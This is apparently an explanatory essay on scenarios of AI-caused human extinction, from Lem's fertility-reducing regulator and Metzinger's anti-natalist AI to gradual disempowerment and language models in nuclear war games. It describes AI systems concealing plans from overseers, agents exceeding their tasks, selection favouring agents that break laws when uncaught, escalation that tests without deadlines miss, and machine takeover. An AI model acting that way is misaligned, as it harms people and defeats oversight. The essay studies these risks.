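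According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that many of the common objections apply to both theories and has looked for new ones that apply only to negative utilitarianism. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism to focus on people's needs, so that it no longer implies a duty to end all sentient life.

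Utilitarians often respond to such cases by saying that killing would hardly ever have the best results in real life. This is a good answer when the killer is a human ruler, whose weapon might fail or leave millions injured. It would be weaker for a superintelligence that could predict the results much better and replace everyone it killed. An absolute rule against killing would be more reliable, but it might still leave a machine free to prevent births.

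### Lem's regulator

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined a machine that controls people or reduces their numbers for their own good, without being aware that it does so. The machine regulates a country's economy. It finds statistical connections between events and uses them to keep the standard of living steady. Neither the machine nor its makers can explain how it reaches a decision.

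The regulator calculates that the population is growing too fast for living standards to hold. It first considers putting a harmless chemical in the water supply that would make women fertile on only a few days a year. Its makers have required it to publish its plans, so a board of human advisers can stop this plan. Lem expects that after several refusals the regulator would try less direct methods, such as encouraging late marriage or rewarding small families.

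Eventually the regulator comes across a medicine that prevents tooth decay. The medicine also causes a genetic mutation, which is harmless unless combined with a second mutation caused by a popular baldness cure. People who inherit both are less fertile. The regulator has no information about genes. It has detected only that population growth slows where people use the tooth medicine, and it reports this to the board. The advisers test the medicine on animals, which haven't taken the baldness cure, and find no effect on fertility. The regulator then promotes the medicine.

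Turchin and Denkenberger retell Lem's story with toothpaste and an AI that people had asked to stop population growth, and they blame the dangerous goal. In Lem's version, nobody sets that goal. The regulator is supposed to maintain prosperity and comes to treat births as a threat to it. Goertzel's rule against unpopular actions wouldn't help, because the regulator has no awareness of what it is doing and so can't warn anyone.

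More careful testing would not necessarily help either. If 1,000 products were in use, the advisers would have to test 499,500 combinations to find every harmful pair, and more than 166 million to find every harmful set of three.

Lem admitted that his example was crude, but he thought the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug for pregnant women caused severe birth defects, made it believable. The scenario still falls far short of extinction. The regulator's goal is a stable population, which would not require further reductions once births had fallen far enough. The mutations would remain after people stopped taking the medicine, but people without them would have more children, so the mutations would become rarer over time.

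### Whether a clever machine would know better

Lem's regulator does not foresee that people would object. A superintelligence surely would, but it could still go ahead, although many people find this hard to believe. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a machine can understand what people meant without aiming at it. If its goal is a lower birth rate, a correct prediction that people will be furious matters only if their anger would affect the birth rate, and could even be a reason to keep the plan secret.

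People can also understand a purpose without adopting it. A tax adviser may know what a law was supposed to achieve and still look for a loophole. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet people who know this still use contraception. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognised that they were exceeding their task.

Turchin and Denkenberger list overly literal obedience as a classic way for a benevolent AI to go wrong. They think it could happen with almost any short set of commands, which is one reason human legal systems are so large. Current language models are much better at working out what people mean than this suggests, as Thorstad's cancer example illustrates. Developers can also try to make people's intentions part of the machine's goal. It is still uncertain whether training makes a machine care about those intentions or only recognise them well.

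### A benevolent argument against being born

Even a machine that cared about human values might decide that humanity should end. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that fully respects people's interests and understands those interests better than people do. It finds that humans and other animals suffer much more than they realise, and that bad experiences outweigh good ones in almost every life.

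The machine also notices that people consider helping someone who is suffering more urgent than making a contented person happier. It infers that, on reflection, they care most about reducing suffering. Nobody can suffer from not existing, so the machine concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings came into existence. People can't accept this because evolution has given them what Metzinger calls "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on living.

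Metzinger, a German philosopher, intends the scenario to show that a machine could reach this view for purely ethical reasons, not to predict that one will. He accepts that the machine's claim about suffering might be false, or that the machine could make it false by changing human brains so that people's lives became good overall.

That claim would be very hard to check. Knutsson, who thinks that sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall, cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. One gave chickens raised for meat a 3, and the other gave them a −8. A machine that dismissed people's reports about their own lives as biased would need another way to measure suffering, and Metzinger doesn't specify one.

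Gloor objects in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* that there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. If the machine learned people's values from their choices, it would never conclude that wanting to live was a bias. If it instead worked out what people would want after reflection, its conclusion would depend on how its makers had told it to resolve people's inconsistencies. Gloor also thinks Metzinger leaves out people's life goals, which can give meaning to a life with a lot of suffering.

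If Gloor is right, the machine's conclusion would follow from choices its makers had made, perhaps without noticing, and not from a discovery of what people really value. The machine would still be dangerous if they had already given it control of the world.

The outcome would also depend on how the machine acted on its conclusion. Anti-natalists think it is wrong or harmful to bring people into existence, but they generally don't call for killing anyone. Metzinger's machine might only try to persuade people to stop having children, though he predicts that they would go to war against it. Humanity would survive if the machine accepted their refusal, but if it treated the refusal as another symptom of existence bias, it might reduce births without their consent.

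### How long small families would take

A machine that kept families small would need centuries to end the species. Women must have about 2.1 children on average to keep a population steady, slightly more than two because some girls die before they can become mothers and slightly more boys are born than girls. If every woman had one child, each generation would be 2.1 times smaller than the last. Starting from 8.2 billion people, the population after *g* generations would be roughly

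N = 8.2 billion ÷ 2.1^g

The population would fall below 1,000 after 22 generations, or about 650 years at roughly 30 years per generation. It would take about nine more generations to reach the last person, although such a small population might die out sooner if its members lived far apart.

| Children per woman | Generations until fewer than 1,000 people remain | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
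| 0.5 | 12 | 330 years |
| 1 | 22 | 650 years |
| 1.5 | 48 | 1,400 years |
| 1.9 | 160 | 4,800 years |

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that falling numbers and a shrinking role could put humans in the position of an endangered species in about 100 years. At one child per woman, there would still be about 690 million people by then, so reaching an endangered species' numbers that soon would require far fewer births or many more deaths. If Goertzel's guardian held the rate at one child per woman and left on schedule after 200 years, about 58 million people would remain.

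The slow route to extinction would require whatever kept families small to last about 650 years. It would have to survive changes in religion, politics and technology, including any machines that could carry a pregnancy. People would also have plenty of time to respond. The population would fall to about 420 million within four generations, and anyone who still had power and wanted humanity to continue could encourage larger families.

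The decline would also have to include everyone. Suppose one person in a million, about 8,200 people, belonged to a community where women had three children each, and their descendants stayed and did the same. The world's population would stop falling after about 13 generations, at roughly 1.4 million. By the 22nd generation, when fewer than 1,000 other people remained, the community would have about 21 million members. To end the species, a machine would have to find every such group and keep its birth rate below replacement for centuries.

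## Gradual displacement by an economy of machines

An economy of machines could displace people much faster than a guardian that limited births, even if nobody wanted it to. If machines did all the paid work and could outbid people for land, farmers might stop growing food because it was no longer profitable.

### From office work to farmland

Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide mostly describes how people lose the power to object, and it ends with solar panels on farmland. In the story, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common assistants from 2027. People befriend the robots, which listen patiently and keep secrets. Many robots argue that they are sentient, either because they are told to or because of their training. More and more countries give certain robots the same legal rights as humans.

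Meanwhile, politicians come close to promising that they will do whatever their AI advisers recommend. The economy improves, and some countries let AI systems stand for office. Some also ban people from owning highly intelligent robots, because they consider it slavery. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons who pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do almost all the work. They also become the main buyers of goods, and humans become a minority of voters.

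In one region after another, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines then become more profitable than crops. Food runs short. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and machines treat the violent protesters as pests and kill them. Within a few years after the world abandons agriculture, most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

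This scenario depends most on who legally owns the robots. If people still owned them, they could buy food with the robots' earnings. The scenario therefore requires people to give up ownership before they need the income.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers a general theory of how this could happen without any machine seeking power. People steer economies, states and cultures deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

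In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, and their customers usually pay for it with wages too. If machines did the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

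Governments have had reasons to educate their citizens and give them political rights, because governments depend on citizens for taxes and armies. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order or join a coup. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would depend much less on its citizens.

The argument about culture is similar. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If machines wrote, read and passed on ideas, an ideology could keep spreading even if it was bad for every human.

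Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on the state for their living just when it stopped depending on them for revenue. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

They expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for machines. And if people expect machines to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which makes machines the better choice sooner.

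The theory describes a mild outcome and a severe one. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are today, but their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink towards zero. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy. Only absolute disempowerment directly threatens people's lives.

### Selection among machines

Harmful systems might spread even if most developers wanted to build harmless ones. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases this claim on three conditions that are enough for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so software can meet them. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement on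 the same technology as Google's more successful Chrome.

AI agents could easily meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different jobs, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever works. Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable.

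Suppose the number of strict agents grows by 10 per cent with each round of updates and the number of lax agents by 20 per cent. If 1 per cent of agents are lax at first, their share after *n* rounds is

share = (0.01 × 1.2ⁿ) / (0.01 × 1.2ⁿ + 0.99 × 1.1ⁿ)

They become the majority after 53 rounds. That would take about 1,600 years with human generations of 30 years, but only about a year with weekly software updates.

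Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish", meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. His argument is weaker while people choose which agents spread. Farmers and breeders made wheat and dogs more useful to humans, and buyers who could recognise a cheating agent might do the same with AI. Hendrycks replies that buyers can reward an agent that only seems useful, and that agents that are hard to switch off will tend to last. He accepts that enough international coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection. His main conclusion is that humans could lose control of their future, which is a weaker claim than extinction.

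### An economy without human customers

In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander had already imagined where such competition might end. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The batteries' inventor wants to improve the world, the workers are supporting their families and the chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces all of them with software and robots because that is more profitable. An automated investment fund then buys the company. It now makes batteries for lorries that carry materials between other automated companies, and nobody involved wants the batteries for any human purpose.

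A simpler version needs only two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses those robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other and keep expanding forever without a human customer.

Alexander sees a serious problem with this idea. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sell to people, and so on, so a closed loop could form only by accident. Every chain of shareholders should also end with a human. He gives a small example of an accidental loop, in which two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. Software can evidently stop tracking what customers want, but these algorithms only changed a price and didn't produce anything.

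Small errors could also add up if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from any human customer. A company that pursued only shareholder value might not need its shareholders alive if automated investors could take their place. Alexander doubted any of this would happen, because he expected a superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around AI.

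### Wheat against solar panels

Critch and Tsimerman give no figures for the step from crops to solar panels, but round numbers show that it is plausible for a single field. In the last row, other costs are assumed to be 70 per cent of revenue for a wheat farmer and 90 per cent for a solar company, since the solar company has to pay for its panels.

| One hectare for one year | Wheat | Solar power |
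|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 tonnes | 500 megawatt-hours |
| Price | $250 per tonne | $40 per megawatt-hour |
| Revenue | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Left for the landowner | $300 | $2,000 |

The solar output figure is cautious. Mark and Greta Bolinger found in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (2022) that large American plants typically produce about 1,000 megawatt-hours per hectare.

Solar power already earns more in this comparison, yet farmers still grow wheat on most suitable land, partly because demand for electricity is limited. Panels on 60 million hectares, about 4 per cent of the world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, could supply the roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours that people generated in 2023. Long before panels covered that much land, they would produce more power in sunny hours than people wanted, and the price would collapse. Demand would have to rise about 27-fold before panels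 filled an area equal to all that cropland, and developers could first build in deserts such as the Sahara, which covers about 900 million hectares.

The law also protects farmland. Italy, for example, banned most new ground-mounted solar panels on agricultural land in 2024.

The third reason is that people can pay for food. An adult living entirely on wheat would need about 270 kilograms a year, so one hectare feeds about 15 people. To earn as much from wheat as from panels, the landowner in the table would need about $675 a tonne, or about $180 for one person's wheat for a year. If panels were free and a solar company offered the landowner the full $20,000, that wheat would cost about $1,400. Most people alive today could pay that if they had to, but people living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, could not.

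Mass starvation by this route would therefore require machines to create far more demand for land than today's electricity market does, and billions of people to have almost no income.

### From lost wages to lost income

When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved on to others. They may not be able to do this with AI, which could learn the new tasks too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how wages could then fall below what people need to live on. Companies could multiply AI workers much faster than they could build factories, so a huge workforce would compete for limited equipment, and each extra worker would add less to output.

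A common textbook formula gives an idea of the size of the effect. If *K* is the amount of equipment and *L* the number of workers, human or machine, then output *Y* and the wage *w* are

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

w = (2/3) × (K/L)^(1/3)

If the workforce grows 1,000-fold while equipment grows tenfold, output rises 215-fold but the wage falls by 78 per cent. If equipment later catches up, the wage returns to its original level. Wages would stay low only if the economy ran short of something it couldn't easily expand, such as land. The formula also treats human and machine workers as interchangeable, so it leaves out jobs that customers want a human to do.

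Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. High wages in the early years of AI would therefore not prove that people's jobs were safe.

The loss of jobs could also be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a formal model with two possible patterns. In one, companies employ both people and machines, and the human share shrinks smoothly as the machines improve. In the other, some companies use only people and others use only machines. A small improvement that makes machine production cheaper can then put all the companies that use only people out of business at once.

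People without wages could still have an income if they owned the machines. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson considers this the main flaw in the economic argument. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to owners, who are human. If machines do earn wages, they may earn very little, because companies can quickly build more computers to compete with them, and governments can tax what they earn. He sees no competitive pressure for machines to own property, because a person can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

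Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a similar future, in which humans live far from the cities of a machine economy, "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement" on their investments in it (quoted in Econlib, 2016). Econlib's reviewer finds it bizarre to call such people marginalised.

But most people own little that could support them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell explains that the growth of wealth has been naturally limited because tools such as hammers are worth less when there are too few people to use them. Robots could remove that limit by doing the work themselves. Without strong redistribution, he expects inequality to keep growing. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this forecast still assumes that humans remain the main owners, that they can make sensible investment decisions when machines outthink them, and that everyone respects property rights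 indefinitely.

History gives some reason to doubt these assumptions. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its great initial wealth. Losing savings is also more dangerous for people who can't work, because they can't earn the money back.

The legal status of machines could make a large difference. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots own themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead proposes letting AI agents operate through companies with human owners, and responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that the profits from automated labour would go to those owners. An agent might still want to spend the company's money on its own goals, but an owner who noticed would have a strong reason to stop it.

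Even a tiny share of a vast economy could feed everyone, unless food became much more expensive. At $1,400 each, food for 8.2 billion people would cost $11.5 trillion a year, which is about a tenth of the world's current output but only 0.01 per cent of an economy 1,000 times larger. But the price of land might rise with the economy, and feeding everyone on wheat would take about 550 million hectares, roughly a third of all cropland, however many robots there were.

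Food doesn't have to come from fields, though. Leger and colleagues calculated in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production* (2021) that microbes grown using solar power could yield at least twice as many calories per hectare as any staple crop, and more than ten times as much protein. A machine economy could presumably raise those yields further, if someone were able and willing to pay for it.

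### From lost income to lost protection

People who own nothing would depend on others to feed them, most likely through the state. *Position* (2026) warns that governments would lose their incentive to look after citizens once their revenue came from AI instead of workers. It compares them to "rentier states", which live off oil or another resource and depend little on their people's labour. It argues that lawmakers should pass a tax on AI use before that incentive disappears.

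*Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and free health care. Oil wealth has let the Saudi monarchy give its citizens very little say in government, but they haven't starved. These countries are much better evidence that people could lose political power than that they would lose their food.

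Oil states, however, still need people to staff their armies and police. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would remove this last check. There would be no soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd, and surveillance might let a government stop a revolt before it began.

Davidson agrees that this could leave most people powerless, but he doubts that everyone would lose power. The heads of governments and AI companies would still control the machines. If the machines did what they were told, these leaders could ask them for honest warnings of any threat to the leaders' position. The leaders would also be few and would deal with one another repeatedly, which would make it easier for them to agree on limits to competition. He guesses that a future in which every human loses power despite well-behaved AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe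 from misaligned AI.

One reply is that leaders might keep their formal authority after losing their real influence, and Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about permanent disempowerment. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But English kings knew they were losing power, much of it through civil war and revolution, and today's leaders might put up a similar fight.

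Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios generally leave out resistance. People who expected machines to make them powerless would organise, and governments might change course. He finds that the theory of Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He predicts that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

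In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people resist, but only after robots have most of the money and votes. The outcome therefore depends on whether people act while employers and armies still need them. Davidson is optimistic that they would, because a gradual process would give them time to understand the danger and they could use AI to help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because each country or company that held back might fall behind those that did not.

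### From lost protection to death

Most writers on gradual displacement argue only that humans would lose power. Chin's diagram of gradual loss of control includes people who can't afford basic necessities, but its stated outcome is a loss of autonomy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude mainly that humanity could permanently lose power. They add that this could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and the loss of power would be worldwide.

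Critch goes much further in a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimating a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand over the Earth to machines and go extinct as a result, through pollution, resource depletion, war or some combination. He puts most of that probability on a handover in the 2030s and expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. The estimate is his personal judgement, and the quoted passage includes no calculation to support it.

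If Davidson is right about who would keep power, even the worst version of this future would not cause extinction, because a small elite would survive. The owners of the machines could let billions of people starve and still have food for themselves.

People who grow their own food might also survive, since they don't need wages to eat. Machines would have little use for much of their land, because solar panels produce less power in cloudy valleys and near the poles. The last of these families would starve only if machines spread onto even this poor land, or if their industry poisoned or overheated the places they had left alone.

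## People who use machines to kill on a global scale

In some scenarios, people use machines to kill deliberately, whereas a machine economy could starve people without anyone wanting them dead. Critch and Tsimerman tell one story of deliberate killing about states, one about companies and one about small groups. War, mutiny and terrorism are much older than AI, so these stories depend on what AI would add to them.

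### States and automated red lines

In the story about states, robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, so countries need less from one another and have less to lose by fighting. Countries replace soldiers with drones, at first to save lives. Because people can't direct tens of millions of drones at once, AI systems take over almost all the decisions. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations program their fleets to attack as soon as a rival crosses a "red line". The attack crosses one of the rival's own red lines, and the rival's fleet hits back harder. Leaders who try to reverse the escalation look weak at home. The machines keep fighting even as the people they defend die, and the war eventually kills almost everyone.

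Both the strength and the speed of the replies matter. If each attack triggers a reply *k* times as strong, then after *n* replies

intensity = kⁿ × the first attack

If each reply is 10 per cent weaker than the last, the fighting has almost stopped after 50 replies. If each is 20 per cent stronger, the fighting is about 9,100 times as intense by then. Leaders would have seven weeks to notice and hold back at one reply a day, but less than a minute at one a second. More time doesn't guarantee peace. European governments had about five weeks between the assassination in Sarajevo and the general war of 1914.

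Drone fleets would run out of drones long before the fighting reached a global scale. A war that killed most people would need far more destructive weapons, such as nuclear weapons. AI might make governments quicker to use them. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* raises the possibility that future systems could make the oceans "transparent", so that missile submarines could no longer hide. Nuclear powers rely on these submarines to retaliate after a surprise attack. A government that expected to lose them would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, or to automate its retaliation.

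### Language models in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested how language models behave in a crisis by putting them in charge of eight invented countries. The models, which are now several generations old, tended to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more detailed test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

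Models used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 per cent of the games. They never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A safety test without deadlines would have made it look far more restrained than it was.

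Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that this rule could only make actions more severe. Each nuclear move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of rising by one to three steps, and this happened 46 times. The post also notes that nuclear strikes occurred in a much smaller share of moves than of games. Even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes on military facilities, or anything worse, in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

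Other tests have used different set-ups and found very different rates.

| Test | Models | What the models had to do | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | Play a whole crisis against another model | Battlefield use in 95% of games |
| Touchent | 9 | Choose the last move against an enemy that can't retaliate | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | Answer multiple-choice questions as adviser to a real country | Under 2% of answers |

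In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) presented the decision to launch a nuclear strike as a move in a board game, because several models had refused to answer when asked about it directly. Touchent didn't mention civilians and told the models that their leaders expected to win. A launch always guaranteed victory, but in one scenario the model's side was certain to win without one. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 of its English runs of that scenario, while Claude Opus 4.6 never launched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

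*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with questions that were closer to a request for advice. The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. They recommended either use or threats in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The study had no human answers for comparison.

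None of these models could launch anything. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that abstract games like Payne's offer little insight into real escalation. In his own simulations, which use detailed scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, nuclear use usually stays limited. It tends to begin when a country is about to lose a war, before its survival is at stake.

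A model could still influence a launch without the authority to order it. Military staff might ask it to assess an enemy's intentions or draw up options. Jensen and colleagues asked each question about a crisis five times and got the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. An officer who asked once could not know whether the model would give different advice if asked again.

### Who can order a nuclear launch

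According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China publicly agreed to this with the United States in November 2024. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call the agreement a valuable first step. They say the Pentagon currently gives nuclear uses of AI a lower priority than uses in planning, intelligence and office work.

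Such promises are hard to check, because governments can count missile silos by satellite but can't inspect software that way. They have also been reluctant to accept a binding rule. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reported that no nuclear power had given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but that none had supported a December 2025 United Nations resolution calling for exclusive human control. Citing the South China Morning Post, it said that Russia, China and the United States were discussing an agreement at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

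The promises cover the decision to launch, but AI could affect the warnings and analysis that lead up to it. People often trust a computer that has usually been right. If the computer falsely reported an attack, a president could keep full control of the weapons and still start a war by mistake.

The best-known system for automating part of a nuclear launch is older than modern AI. The Soviet Union built "Dead Hand", also called Perimeter, so that it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Under certain conditions, the system could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build its own version.

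Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a government would automate its threats to get what it wants. Threats to start a nuclear war are hard to believe, because carrying one out would probably destroy the country that made it. A leader who handed the decision to a machine might no longer be able to back down, which would make the threat more convincing.

To test whether automation makes nuclear threats more convincing, researchers described a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia to more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Russia threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In one version humans controlled the strike, and in the other a computer would launch it if it detected the intervention. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that the public was over 13 per cent more likely to believe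 the automated threat. Politicians were about 9 per cent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence when the threat was automated. Most people didn't change their position.

Governments normally want their countries to survive, so they are unlikely to seek extinction. The experiment suggests why a government might still give up the control that lets it stop a war. But losing control of one arsenal wouldn't by itself kill people in countries that had no part in the war. For everyone to die, the fighting would have to draw in almost every country, or its effects would have to reach the countries that stayed out.

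### Companies with their own armies

In the story about companies, robotics firms own fleets that can mine, manufacture and build more robots by 2029. Governments feel threatened, but most legislatures can't agree on what to do. Employees who trust their government resign, so those who remain are increasingly hostile to it. One firm then destroys some foreign spy drones and, without permission, attacks the country that sent them. Its own government tries to control the firm, which responds with a secret cyberattack. The government traces the attack and sends in the military. Robotics companies elsewhere fear they will be next, and several civil wars break out at once.

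In one scenario, a company secretly develops a biological weapon and a vaccine for its own staff. After a government attacks another company, the first company releases the weapon worldwide and tries to use the vaccine to bargain for safety. The talks fail, and most people die within months.

Companies have had armies before. The East India Company had roughly 260,000 soldiers at its height. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, sent an armed column towards Moscow but turned back within about a day, after its leader accepted a deal. Both companies relied on soldiers who could desert and suppliers who could stop supplying them. A company whose robots built and repaired one another would not depend on such soldiers or suppliers.

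No company is in that position today. AI developers buy their chips from other firms, and their data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. A government that felt threatened could cut off the power or seize the buildings. The story therefore depends on governments watching companies become self-sufficient over years without stopping them. Critch and Tsimerman attribute this inaction to political deadlock.

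Releasing the weapon is also a poor way to bargain. The company could first have threatened to release it, then offered to hold back in return for peace. Critch and Tsimerman attribute the decision to desperation, which is plausible, but even this company wants its own people to live. If its vaccine works, its staff survive, so humanity would go extinct only if the vaccine failed or something else killed them later.

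### People who want everyone dead

The third story is about people who want humanity to end. Companies sell realistic simulations of the world, and some customers use them to commit crimes they wouldn't risk in real life. They compete online to simulate the most shocking atrocity. Talk of destroying humanity becomes common, partly because people can pass it off as a joke, but several groups mean it. They and their AI systems rehearse a worldwide attack in the simulations until they have dealt with everything that could go wrong, and then they carry it out in the real world.

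The motives that Critch and Tsimerman suggest include revenge for past genocides or harm to the environment, a wish to end suffering, and the feeling of power that killing everyone might bring. They cite the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement to show that groups have openly favoured extinction. The movement is weak evidence for their scenario because it asks people to choose not to have children and doesn't advocate killing anyone.

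The philosopher Émile Torres complained in *Agential Risks* (2016) that scholars had studied dangerous technologies closely but neglected the people who might use them to destroy the world. Torres's work on "omnicidal agents" discusses apocalyptic believers, radical environmentalists, people who think ending humanity would be a moral act, and individuals with a grudge against the whole species. Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, belongs in the last group. He wrote in his journal that nobody should survive, but he had the means to kill only people around him.

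Such people are clearly rare, although nobody knows how rare. Suppose that one person in 100 million would kill everyone if they could, which would be about 82 people worldwide. If *N* people have the ability, and ability has nothing to do with motive, the chance that at least one of them has the motive is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^N

| People with the ability | Chance that at least one would use it |
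|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1% |
| 10 million | 10% |
| 100 million | 63% |

The figure of one in 100 million is invented, but any very small number would give a similar pattern. The rarity of the motive protects people well when few have the ability to kill on this scale, but much less when millions do. AI could therefore increase the danger without making anyone more violent. The calculation may overstate the risk, because people who intensely hate humanity may be less likely to complete years of scientific training. But AI could weaken that protection too, by making the training less necessary.

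Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, came closer than most to having both motive and means. In 1995 its members released a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. The group had around 10,000 followers in Japan, trained scientists and plenty of money. It also tried to make biological weapons, but these are not known to have killed anyone. Even Aum may not have wanted everyone dead, because its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that his followers would survive a coming final war.

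Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They concluded that the group's strict hierarchy made its weapons programmes easy to start and fund, but made mistakes hard to correct. Members also lacked skills that people learn by doing. The police were slow to act, but the threat of raids disrupted the work.

An AI system might have helped with some of these problems. It could have questioned a bad plan, if Asahara had been willing to listen, and supplied expertise that the group would otherwise have had to recruit. A smaller group is also easier to keep secret. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of going to the police, the chance that nobody does is about 8 per cent for a group of 50 and 77 per cent for a group of five. But the company that runs a commercial AI system can monitor a group's conversations and report it. This protection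 disappears if the group runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can test whether AI advice can replace practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks representing the steps needed to produce a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their developers' filters for dangerous requests.

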